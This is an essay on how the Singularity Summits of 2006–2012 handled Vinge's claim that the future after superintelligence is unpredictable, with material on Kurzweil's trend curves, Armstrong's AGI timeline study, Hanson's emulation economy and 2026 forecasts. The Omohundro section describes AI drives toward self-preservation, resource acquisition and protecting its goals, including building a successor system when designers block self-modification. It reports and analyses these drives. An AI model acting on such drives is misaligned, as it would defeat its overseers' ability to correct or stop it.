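# How the Singularity Summits of 2006–2012 treated the claim that the future after superintelligence is unpredictable

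## Vinge's claim and the seven Singularity Summits

The Singularity Summits were seven annual public conferences on the future of technology, especially artificial intelligence, held in California and New York from 2006 to 2012. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-sponsored the first and ran the others. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, who called the creation of smarter-than-human minds a "singularity". Vinge argued that nobody living before the singularity could foresee the world after it, but many speakers at the summits described that world anyway.

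A superintelligence is an artificial or enhanced mind far more capable than any human at most intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most of the intellectual work a human can. Vinge thought the step from AGI to superintelligence would be short.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge used the word "singularity" in print in a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*. In the column, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes in its *Singularity* entry, he compared the change to the centre of a black hole and wrote that the world would pass "far beyond our understanding". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA symposium, laid out the reasoning and is the standard statement of the claim.

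Vinge argued that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence through AI programs, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. Once such minds existed, they would drive progress instead of humans, and progress would speed up, partly because they could design still smarter minds. The statistician I. J. Good had described this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Vinge compared the jump to the one from animals to humans. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection lets them, while humans run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from animals.

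Our tools for predicting the future, from economic theory to a novelist's sense of character, all come from a world where humans were the most intelligent agents. Vinge left this premise mostly unstated, but it underlies his conclusion that the singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He drew some of his evidence from his own field, reporting that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the event.

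The argument is good against models of human behaviour, but it is much less clear that every useful model is of this kind. Physics is not, and perhaps parts of economics, or of the theory of how agents pursue goals, are not either. Much of the forecasting at the summits was a search for models that would still apply after superintelligence.

Vinge himself made some forecasts about the era after superintelligence. He separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind, and doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand dog-years, would ever reach a human insight. At the end of Vinge (1993), he guessed that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at bandwidths far above speech or writing, and would copy and merge pieces of themselves. He thought these abilities were also the reason the era would be so hard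 to grasp, since our notions of self, and even of good and evil, assume separate minds with slow links between them.

It helps to pull apart three questions that talk about the singularity tends to run together:

- **When will it arrive?** A forecast of the date by which AGI will exist is a timeline prediction. Vinge gave a date range for the next stage: he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.
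- **What will superintelligence broadly do?** Vinge's answer, that people cannot foresee it, is the event horizon claim. The name refers to the boundary of a black hole, past which no outside observer can see.
- **Could people understand the result?** Vinge said no, even if someone came back and described it. This stronger claim is unintelligibility.

We might correctly predict from a hardware trend when superintelligence will arrive without knowing what it will do. A farmer in 1400 could not have predicted the telephone, but would have understood an explanation of one. Vinge made a harsher comparison in a March 2008 interview, remarking that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing. Orban (2024) published the interview in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, after Vinge's death.

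People had argued over Vinge's singularity concept before the summits began. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them.

### The conferences and their records

The first summit was a free one-day event at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. An online listing by michaelroyames (2006) put the seating at around 1,800. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program was the host. In a correction appended to Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, the Singularity Institute's director, Tyler Emerson, insisted that it was a Stanford event and that the Institute was only a co-sponsor. The organiser's later history, MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, gives the Institute a larger role, naming it as a founder along with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter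 Thiel.

The 2007 summit was in San Francisco in September, and the 2008 one in San Jose on 25 October. From 2009 the conference alternated between New York (2009 and 2011) and the San Francisco Bay Area (2010 and 2012). By then it was bigger and more expensive. Myers (2009), in the *Forbes* report *Machine Intelligence*, counted more than 800 people at the 92nd Street Y in New York, with weekend tickets at $498. According to MIRI, a summit usually had about 25 speakers over two days.

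The surviving record is large but uneven. The Institute had put full video and audio of the first summit online by May 2007, according to Boing Boing (2007), and MIRI's page links to audio of most talks from all seven years. Transcripts, which volunteers typed, are less complete. Most talks from 2007 and 2012 have one, but none from 2008 does. The transcripts are also not always verbatim. In the comments under *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, one volunteer mentions rewording a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom down to almost a third of its length. The transcript of Vinge's 2012 talk misspells the names of the novelists David Brin and Karl Schroeder as "David Grinn" and "Carl Schrader". Attendees' notes and live blogs also survive, but they vary a lot. The blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), for example, dismissed one talk as a "hodgepodge" but admitted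 to having been busy setting up to blog.

### Stanford, 2006: a question for Hofstadter

The organisers of the first summit defined the singularity in Vinge's terms. An attendee's blog post, *Is the singularity near?*, quotes the printed programme, which describes the singularity as a hypothesised "event horizon" beyond which "our models of the future cease to give reliable answers". The event's website, which Dick Lepre quoted at length on Daily Kos, added a premise Vinge had left unstated, that models based on past trends in human behaviour would become obsolete. The organisers printed Yogi Berra's joke about predictions being hard, especially about the future, on the back of the booklet.

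Yet the same organisers had asked their speakers for predictions. The press release, which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) circulated in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, lists questions for nine of the speakers. The organisers asked Bostrom whether superintelligence would help reduce existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war. They asked Kurzweil whether the take-off would be gradual or rapid, and how humans would stay in control. They asked Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, how likely it was that a "vast computational network of superminds" would eclipse or absorb humanity in the next few decades.

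That question covers both a date and an outcome. By the programme's definition, Hofstadter could hope to say something reliable about the date but very little about whether the superminds would eclipse us, absorb us or do something else. A more charitable reading is possible, because the programme called the horizon "hypothesized" and referred to reliable answers, which leaves room for unreliable ones. Still, read together, the two documents don't suggest that the organisers thought the subject was impossible to forecast.

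Hofstadter called his talk "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006), a blog post from the day after, says he used his own cartoons to refute Kurzweil's prediction that people will upload their minds to computers. In *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, a blogger who later watched the video wrote that Hofstadter was sceptical about the short timescales and worried that mainstream science was neither taking the core ideas seriously nor producing serious arguments against them. The attendee who copied out the programme thought Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed far more rigorous discussion.

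Hofstadter was franker about his feelings the following year. In September 2007 he told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder (2008), in *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"*, that he supposed machines would eventually reach human intelligence and that he would not want to be there. He said, "Such a world would be too alien for me." He doubted that Kurzweil's uploaded souls would come for a very long time ("Centuries, at least. But I don't know") and thought they would mean the end of human life. His unease rested on a forecast, a fairly detailed picture of the future that he had borrowed from Kurzweil and disliked, although the word "alien" sounds like Vinge.

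### San Francisco, 2007: three schools

At the next summit Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, tried to sort out what people meant by the word. He divided the field into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a bolder strong one. MIRI (2007) posted the division on its blog on 30 September, and Yudkowsky (2007) keeps the text on his own site. In outline:

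| School | Advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can predict with fair precision when new technologies, AI included, will arrive. |
| Event horizon | Vernor Vinge | Minds that improve on ours will make a future different in kind, and weirder than most science fiction. | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
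| Intelligence explosion | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

Yudkowsky illustrated the strong event horizon claim with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level.

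The core claims are compatible. Change can accelerate until it produces smarter minds, those minds can accelerate it further, and the outcome can be stranger than anyone expected. The strong claims conflict, and Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict something about 2099. The event horizon school objects that the forecaster is trying to outguess smarter minds. The intelligence explosion school objects that the curve reflects how fast human engineers work, and after that point they no longer set the pace.

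However, accelerating change and the event horizon conflict only once smarter minds exist. Vinge himself based his range of 2005 to 2030 for their arrival largely on the steady improvement of hardware. Yudkowsky wrote that all three strong claims tend to contradict one another, but he worked through only the Moore's law case. The event horizon also conflicts with his own school, because if the future after smarter minds is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict that those minds will keep improving themselves until they reach superintelligence.

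Many at the 2007 summit accepted Vinge's picture. Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, noted that several presenters likened powerful AI to a black hole. The keynote speaker, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, gave a reason to doubt forecasts that doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence. He said that people who watched the first hot-air balloons over Paris had no basis for speculating about aircraft noise or crowded skies. The world will likewise have changed by the time AGI arrives, so forecasters who imagine it in today's world will get it wrong. This ordinary unpredictability would remain even if Vinge's argument were answered.

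### Vinge on stage, 2008 and 2012

Vinge spoke at two of the seven summits. In San Jose in 2008, he opened the day in conversation with Bob Pisani of CNBC. Modha (2008), an IBM researcher who also spoke, called it the highlight in his blog post *Singularity Summit 2008*. The most useful account is *The Singularity will go mainstream* by Wood (2008), an attendee. According to Wood's notes, Vinge stuck to his forecast of a singularity by 2030, "barring major human disasters", and also said that rapidly improving technology made the future very hard to predict. Wood quotes him as saying that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed" and reports his advice that planners evaluate scenarios instead and that more forecasters read science fiction.

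This claim is milder than the 1993 one because it attributes the difficulty of forecasting to the speed of change, which is already a problem before any superintelligence exists. The claim also fits a little awkwardly with the 2030 date, which came from a trend line. Perhaps the width of the range resolves this, since a 25-year window is much easier to predict from a trend line than a single year.

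Two years later, in *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) distinguished more carefully between the world after the singularity and the run-up to it. He wrote that we knew no more than in 1993 about the world after the singularity, because the intelligence of the top players would be beyond us. Whether we knew more about the run-up was "a more tractable question", and his answer was "maybe 'yes'".

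At the last summit, in *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (2012), Vinge explicitly separated his two claims. He said people had never been entirely comfortable with his claim that the rise of superhuman intelligence was unpredictable, but "that's something you can say about the future anyway". He had also claimed that it would be unintelligible even if a friend could by some magic go forward and report back, and he told the audience, "I still think that."

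In support, he pointed to two talks from earlier the same day. Hanson had described a society of whole-brain emulations, computer models of particular scanned brains that behave as those brains would. Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, had given a talk subtitled "A Quest in Metaphysics". Vinge said that both explored situations that were "seriously strange" and that probably no human had discussed before 1970. But strange situations can still be understood, and Vinge had evidently followed both talks well enough to comment on them. Hanson's emulations are also human minds in a new medium, which puts them nearer to Vinge's weak superhumanity than to the strong kind. The talks make a decent case that the approach to the singularity will be odd, but they give little support to the claim that people could not understand what comes after it.

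Vinge also recounted the best-known reply to his claim. In 1982, just after proposing the term "singularity" on a panel, he talked with the roboticist Hans Moravec on a river boat in Pittsburgh. Moravec did not mind the term, but argued that a person who enhanced their own intelligence in step with the hardware would find the transition smooth and understand it throughout, and said he intended to "ride that curve" himself.

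Moravec's reply answers the claim that the future will be unintelligible, at least for people whose own minds are enhanced. Vinge partly conceded this in the March 2008 interview, saying his claim "may be a moot point" if people become smarter along the way. The reply doesn't help people who remain unenhanced. It doesn't help forecasters either, because understanding comes only with the enhancement. Moravec could expect to understand events in some future decade and still be unable to tell an audience today what they would be. Vinge's 1993 essay had already raised a further difficulty in its passage on immortality, which is that a mind that keeps growing may come to feel little kinship with its original self.

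In 2012, as in 2008, Vinge recommended thinking through many scenarios, including the most extreme ones a person can believe. He had used this exercise to challenge his own view in a talk for the Long Now Foundation on futures without a singularity. At the 2012 summit he described several paths to superhuman intelligence. The one that scared him most was "digital Gaia", a world whose everyday objects all contain networked processors, which he feared would be about as stable as the financial markets. He thought humanity plus the Internet had a good chance of coming first, and that this would put people in a position to guide the other paths.

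Unlike a prediction, a scenario only describes something that could happen, so a planner can prepare for a dozen without believing any one of them. That makes the advice consistent with the event horizon claim so long as the scenarios cover the approach to the Singularity. But Vinge, who held that what came after it was unintelligible, finished with a fairly specific hope about it. He predicted "wildly different forms of cognition", whose differences would be astounding and very helpful to all the life he saw coming in this century.

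## Forecasts from technology trends and economics

Ray Kurzweil brought a forecasting method to the summits that he had published five years before the first one. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he worked out how many calculations per second 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century each delivered for $1,000, and plotted the results on a logarithmic scale. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, but the points curved upwards because the doubling time was getting shorter. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

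Kurzweil explained the curve with a feedback loop. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because engineers design new computers with the help of existing ones. Together these give dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then let spending on computers grow exponentially as well, so that k rises over time. The result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The formula he printed for this case has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, but the curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.) The fitted curve is:

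calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

To turn this into a date, Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing speed. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The curve reaches that level late in 2023, and it is so steep by then that a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only about three years.

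Any single technology, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches a limit, and Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019. He thought the overall growth in computing power would continue because a new technology had taken over each time an earlier one reached its limit. His candidate for the next one was three-dimensional chips.

Speaking to the 2007 summit by video link, Kurzweil predicted that within 15 years a $1,000 laptop would have enough computing power to simulate a human brain, and that AIs would exist before 2030 (Bailey, 2007, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*).

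### Norvig's objection

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted at the same summit that progress in general was accelerating. He pointed out that world GDP had grown at a steady 1.6% a year over the previous century. This figure is probably growth per person, since total output has grown faster. Average life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil replied that his projections were mainly about information technology, and that GDP figures don't reflect how much better products have become. Bailey thought this an excellent point. For example, an Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a new iMac cost $1,149.

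The first half of the reply narrows the claim considerably, but later evidence supports the narrower claim. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI fitted competing curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

The second half is weaker. Kurzweil's essay cites an estimate by two economists that quality improvements had added 1.5% a year to the value of existing goods for 20 years, and that official statistics counted only about 0.5 points of this. Correcting for the difference would add a percentage point to growth every year, but growth would accelerate only if the uncounted improvements got larger each decade. Kurzweil also predicted that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every ten years. If we start from the 3.5% that he gave as the Federal Reserve's safe limit for the United States,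 growth should have reached 7% around 2011 and 14% around 2021. It came nowhere near that, so Norvig was right about the economy as a whole.

Some of Norvig's other evidence is less convincing. According to an attendee's post, *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), he searched Google Scholar for AI papers containing the phrase "unlike previous" and couldn't tell the claims of novelty in recent papers from those of 1968. He concluded that the field was not on the verge of a major discovery. But the search measures how researchers advertise their work, which may not change much even when the work does. One of his examples of a failed forecast also supports Kurzweil. In a 1986 novel set 1,500 years in the future, Arthur C. Clarke imagined an archive of a few billion pages that one user at a time could search in tens of seconds. Google far surpassed it within about 20 years.

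Even if Kurzweil's curve is right in every detail, it shows how much computing $1,000 will buy in 2049 (by his reckoning, as much as all human brains put together), but not what anyone will use it for. He accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" even for human-level AI, and expected the software to come from scanning and reverse-engineering the brain. At the 2009 summit he said the engineering involved in emulating a brain would teach us how intelligence works. The blogger for The New Atlantis complained that he had never explained how it would do so.

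Kurzweil answered Vinge directly. He wrote that in the 1980s he had found it hard to look past the event horizon, but that 20 years of thought had persuaded him that people have "sufficient powers of abstraction to make meaningful statements" about life after the singularity. He predicted that most experience would move into virtual reality, that most intelligence would be non-biological, and that superhuman minds would seem like "transcendent servants" to unenhanced people.

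None of this follows from the curve. His prediction about the servants depends on his belief that the new minds will derive from human brains and carry on human civilisation, which is a claim about how engineers will design AI. Vinge could therefore accept the curve without changing his own view. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, assumed a few more decades of exponential improvement in computing and used it only to argue that minds surpassing ours would arrive.

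### Armstrong's test of the dates

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, tested how well people had predicted when AGI would arrive. For his talk at the last summit, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong, 2012), he used a Singularity Institute database of predictions going back to the 1950s. In the paper behind the talk, which has the same title, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) counted 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline for AGI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor gave a range.

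The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of 50 years between predictions were common. About a third put AGI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without AGI showed much the same pattern. Armstrong also tested the old idea that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Expert predictions looked no different from non-expert ones. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of 33 from non-experts.

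None of this surprised him, because research on expert judgement has found that experts do well when they get quick feedback, and AGI forecasters had never had any. He told the audience to widen their error bars in both directions. Someone asked for his own estimate, and people laughed when he gave an 80% range of 5 to 100 years.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, found that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she traced the result to a column on how each prediction was reached, in which 62 entries were labelled "expert authority". Five people, including Kurzweil, were on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field, and the groups appear to differ, though the data are sparse. The share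 that placed AGI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

Armstrong's co-author, Sotala (2016), accepted the correction but argued, in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, that the main conclusion still held because experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and people rarely become expert at this kind of task. That seems right. The overall cluster at 15 to 25 years also holds, since it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. But a difference between the groups' forecasts does not show which group forecasts better. AGI researchers may have given earlier dates because they knew more, or because optimists choose to work on AGI.

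### Grind, insight and the Riemann hypothesis

The most useful idea in Armstrong's talk is the distinction between predicting "grind" and predicting "insight". Grind is work that gets done if enough people keep at it, such as making a Hollywood blockbuster. We can estimate how long the next one will take from how long earlier ones took. Insight requires a new idea. His example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and he asked whether anyone could guess when it would be proved.

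Armstrong thought many AGI forecasters were predicting insight while pretending to predict grind. In the typical case, which he called "Moore's law, hence AGI", the forecaster works out when computers will match some property of the brain, which is grind, but skips the question of how anyone will get from such a computer to an AGI. Kurzweil at least proposed a way to get from one to the other. Armstrong thought the best timeline predictions were those for whole-brain emulation, because the forecasters broke the problem into steps and argued that each was grind. Even so, when his colleague Anders Sandberg simulated how soon emulation might arrive, the dates spread over the whole century.

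The Riemann proof came 14 years later. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 found with the company's AI, Claude. It was released in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

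This doesn't show that anyone in 2012 could have predicted the date. Armstrong and Sotala noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved, because they know how hard insight is to predict. The paper's other example was the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open in early December 2026.

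The proof does show that insight can come from a process that is partly routine work. Companies put more money and computing into their models, the models improve on measurable tasks, and some of them help to make discoveries. A forecaster might therefore predict roughly when machines will be able to make discoveries of a certain difficulty, without predicting any particular discovery. But we can't infer from one proof, on which a mathematician guided the AI, whether the remaining steps to superintelligence are routine work.

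### Timeline forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters in 2026 mostly extrapolate what AI systems can do, and focus less on hardware prices. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group at first relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that this method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what task length would correspond to an automated coder. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and how quickly that speed-up is growing. Like "Moore's law, hence AGI", this method still extends a trend to a threshold, but the trend measures something much closer to what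 they want to predict.

These forecasters also get some of the feedback that Armstrong found missing. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared their scenario with events and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. Their dates still move a lot. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In November the group shortened its forecasts again, after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

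| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | Ray Kurzweil | AI before 2030 |
| 2007 | Peter Voss, founder of the company Adaptive A.I. | AI almost certainly in less than 10 years, quite likely in less than five |
| 2012 | Stuart Armstrong | AGI between about 2017 and 2112, with 80% confidence |
| November 2026 | Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, likely in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown |

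The comparison is rough because the milestones differ. Voss was wrong. Kurzweil's date looks good, but the hardware forecast that went with it failed by his own 2001 figure for the brain, because no $1,000 laptop of 2022 came near 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Armstrong's range includes 2027, but only towards its early end. The cliché he made fun of also looks good, because 15 to 25 years from 2012 is 2027 to 2037. The people who repeated it deserve little credit, since a forecast whose date is repeatedly pushed back will eventually be right.

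All of these are timeline predictions, and Vinge had made one himself. To challenge the event horizon claim, a forecaster has to describe the world after the predicted date.

### Hanson's society of emulated minds

At the 2012 summit, Robin Hanson's *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) applied standard economics to a world with whole-brain emulations, leaving aside when they would arrive and whether they would be conscious. Hanson had defended this approach in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he admitted that his theory was less testable than physics but said that economists often have useful things to say about unprecedented situations.

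His forecast is conditional. He assumed an early era in which engineers can copy a whole mind but cannot extract part of it or merge copies that have diverged. He also assumed competitive markets with little regulation, because economists predict those best. He looked at the period after the transition, once conditions had stabilized.

Some of Hanson's results assume only a machine that can do most human jobs and that factories can copy. An employer could train one machine and make millions of copies, so wages, including those of humans, would fall to the cost of the machines. Because factories would make workers as well as tools, the economy could double every month or week, or even faster, instead of every 15 years. Humans could no longer live on their wages, but those who owned shares or land would grow rich quickly. He compared them to retirees. We don't kill retirees and take their property,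 partly because that would threaten institutions everyone else relies on.

Other results depend on the minds being human. Firms would copy the most productive people, so most of the population would be copies of perhaps 300 humans. A plumber might start each day by splitting into a thousand copies, each doing a two-hour job. All but one of the copies would then end, and the remaining one would remember a life of two-hour working days.

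Emulations could also run at different speeds, and from this Hanson worked out how far apart they could live. They would mostly meet in virtual reality, which feels natural only if nobody notices the signal delay. Human reaction time is about 0.1 seconds, so a mind running *s* times faster than ours reacts in 0.1/*s* seconds. Light travels 300,000 km a second, and the signal has to go there and back. The greatest distance between two people in a meeting is therefore:

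300,000 × (0.1/*s*) ÷ 2 = 15,000/*s* km

At human speed this is 15,000 km, roughly the scale of the Earth. It falls to about 940 km (which Hanson rounded to 1,000) for minds 16 times faster, about 60 km for minds 256 times faster, and about a metre for minds 16 million times faster. Hanson concluded that emulations would crowd into a few large cities, with the fastest minds in the centre.

This kind of prediction is the most likely to hold up against Vinge's argument, because it depends on the speed of light and hardly at all on what the minds are thinking. Much cleverer minds would face the same delay. But it only covers how close together the minds would have to be to converse quickly, not what they would say.

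An audience member raised Vinge's problem. With change this fast, he said, "there might be things that suddenly crop up that nobody anticipates", and they might destroy the system. Hanson replied that farmers, whose economy doubled every 1,000 years, might have thought a 15-year doubling impossible to handle. He argued that if people can't adapt to change beyond some rate, that limits how fast the economy can grow, so he would have to predict slower growth. This is a good answer to the worry about speed, but it does little to address the worry about surprises, since a new weapon could wreck a slowly growing economy too.

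Hanson had published a more general reply to Vinge in the 1998 discussion. He objected to the goldfish comparison, arguing that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans have general language and a developed science of mind, and can understand the general nature of minds much more capable than their own. He saw "a fog of possibilities" ahead rather than a wall, and asked Vinge to stop calling the future unknowable because the word discouraged people from thinking. Vinge was not persuaded, and in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) he described events after the singularity as being as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

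The flatworm comparison has the same weakness as the goldfish one. But Hanson's objection works better against the claim that superintelligence would be unintelligible than against the event horizon claim, because we can understand how a mind works in general and still fail to predict what it will do.

The 2012 forecast answers part of the event horizon claim. Vinge thought our models would fail because they assume that humans are the most intelligent agents. Emulations would far outperform us, but they would still gossip, fall in love and respond to wages, so much of social science would still apply to them. A huge increase in speed and numbers therefore need not make the future unpredictable. However, the AI systems of 2026 are not copies of scanned brains, and if they reach superintelligence first, we will be able to test only Hanson's results for machines in general.

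Even Hanson's forecast has a limit. When another questioner suggested that minds would eventually merge into one, Hanson agreed that something like that would probably happen, and said that then "it's hard to know what to think of as an individual". Vinge had expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves in this way. Hanson therefore moved the limit of prediction later but did not predict what lies beyond it. The delay is perhaps short in calendar time, because his fastest emulations would experience a year in two seconds and some of them would presumably spend that year working out how to take minds apart.

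## Forecasts from an AI's goals and design

Hanson could apply economics to emulated minds because they were copies of human ones. Other speakers tried to forecast the behaviour of minds not derived from human ones by asking what almost any capable agent would do, whatever its design or goals. A charity and a criminal gang have different aims, but an observer who knows nothing else about them can predict that both want money and that neither wants the police to shut it down.

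### Omohundro's four drives

Steve Omohundro, who ran the AI company Self-Aware Systems, made this kind of argument at the 2007 summit. His talk (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*) began with a version of Vinge's problem. A self-improving AI might seem "extremely unpredictable", because people who understand today's version may not understand the next one. But he argued that self-improvement makes such systems more alike.

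His tool was expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. A rational agent has a utility function, which scores possible futures by how much the agent wants them, and a set of probabilities, which represent its beliefs. For each action it could take, it works out:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

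It then takes the action with the highest total. People don't behave much like this, but Omohundro thought AIs would, because an agent that breaks the rules of the theory wastes resources. Suppose someone prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. They will drive in a circle, wasting time and fuel. An agent with inconsistent beliefs about the odds may accept roulette bets that together lose money wherever the ball lands. According to the theorem Omohundro relied on, an agent with no such weaknesses must behave as an expected utility maximiser.

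Animals keep some of these weaknesses. Omohundro described a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution removes such a flaw only if the situation keeps coming up, but a self-improving AI could look for its flaws in advance and fix them.

He then derived four "drives" that would follow from almost any goal:

- Efficiency. An agent that makes better use of its space, time, matter and energy gets more of what it wants. It will shift resources between its parts until a little extra would do equal good everywhere, much as a well-designed body balances the size of the heart against the size of the lungs.
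- Self-preservation. An agent that someone has switched off usually can't achieve its goals. It will also protect its utility function, because a later version of itself with different goals would work against the present ones.
- Acquisition. More matter and energy make most goals easier to reach. Even a chess machine might want to build a spaceship, since that is where the resources are.
- Creativity. An agent gains by finding new ways to increase its utility. Omohundro thought music, love and poetry could arise like this.

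The drives are tendencies that a designer can override by choosing the goals carefully. Omohundro feared that without that care, the first three could produce something that acts like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". A few weeks later, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) extended the argument to AIs that nobody had designed to improve themselves. Self-improvement makes every later action more effective, so any AI with goals has a reason to attempt it. If its designers stopped it from editing its own code, it could build a second system with the improved design.

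The case for creativity is the weakest of the four. New ways to increase utility could be anything the utility function rewards, and the theory gives no reason to expect poetry in particular. The other three drives are better supported, but they concern how an AI would pursue its goals and leave open what those goals would be. Omohundro (2007) wrote in the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the paper behind the talk, that the best of these traits could bring peace and prosperity and the worst could bring "widespread destruction".

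Even the means are uncertain once there are several agents. The acquisition drive suggests that strong systems will seize the energy of weak ones. But Omohundro described a defence in which the weak system scrambles its energy store and discards the key if attacked, which would give the strong one a reason to trade instead. He admitted that researchers had barely begun to understand the balance between attack and defence.

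### Salamon's four claims

Anna Salamon, who had recently joined the Singularity Institute's research staff, addressed the unpredictability objection in her 2009 summit talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*. She granted that nobody knew who would build AI, what kind they would build, in what year, or what precautions they would take. She said that human minds occupy a small dot in the space of possible minds, and that talking about AI in general is like talking about all the foods that aren't pineapples.

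She then asked the audience to imagine rerunning the history of life. The details would differ each time, but some features, such as eyes and ways of storing energy, would appear in many of the reruns. She looked for features of AI that would recur in the same way.

The comparison flatters the method a little. Biologists know that eyes recur because they can count the lineages in which eyes evolved separately. Nobody has a sample of superintelligences to count, so Salamon had to work out from theory what they would have in common. She made four claims:

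1. Intelligence can transform the world radically.
2. An intelligence explosion may happen suddenly.
3. An explosion that nobody controls would kill us, along with nearly everything we value.
4. A controlled explosion could save us. It would be difficult, but it deserves our attention.

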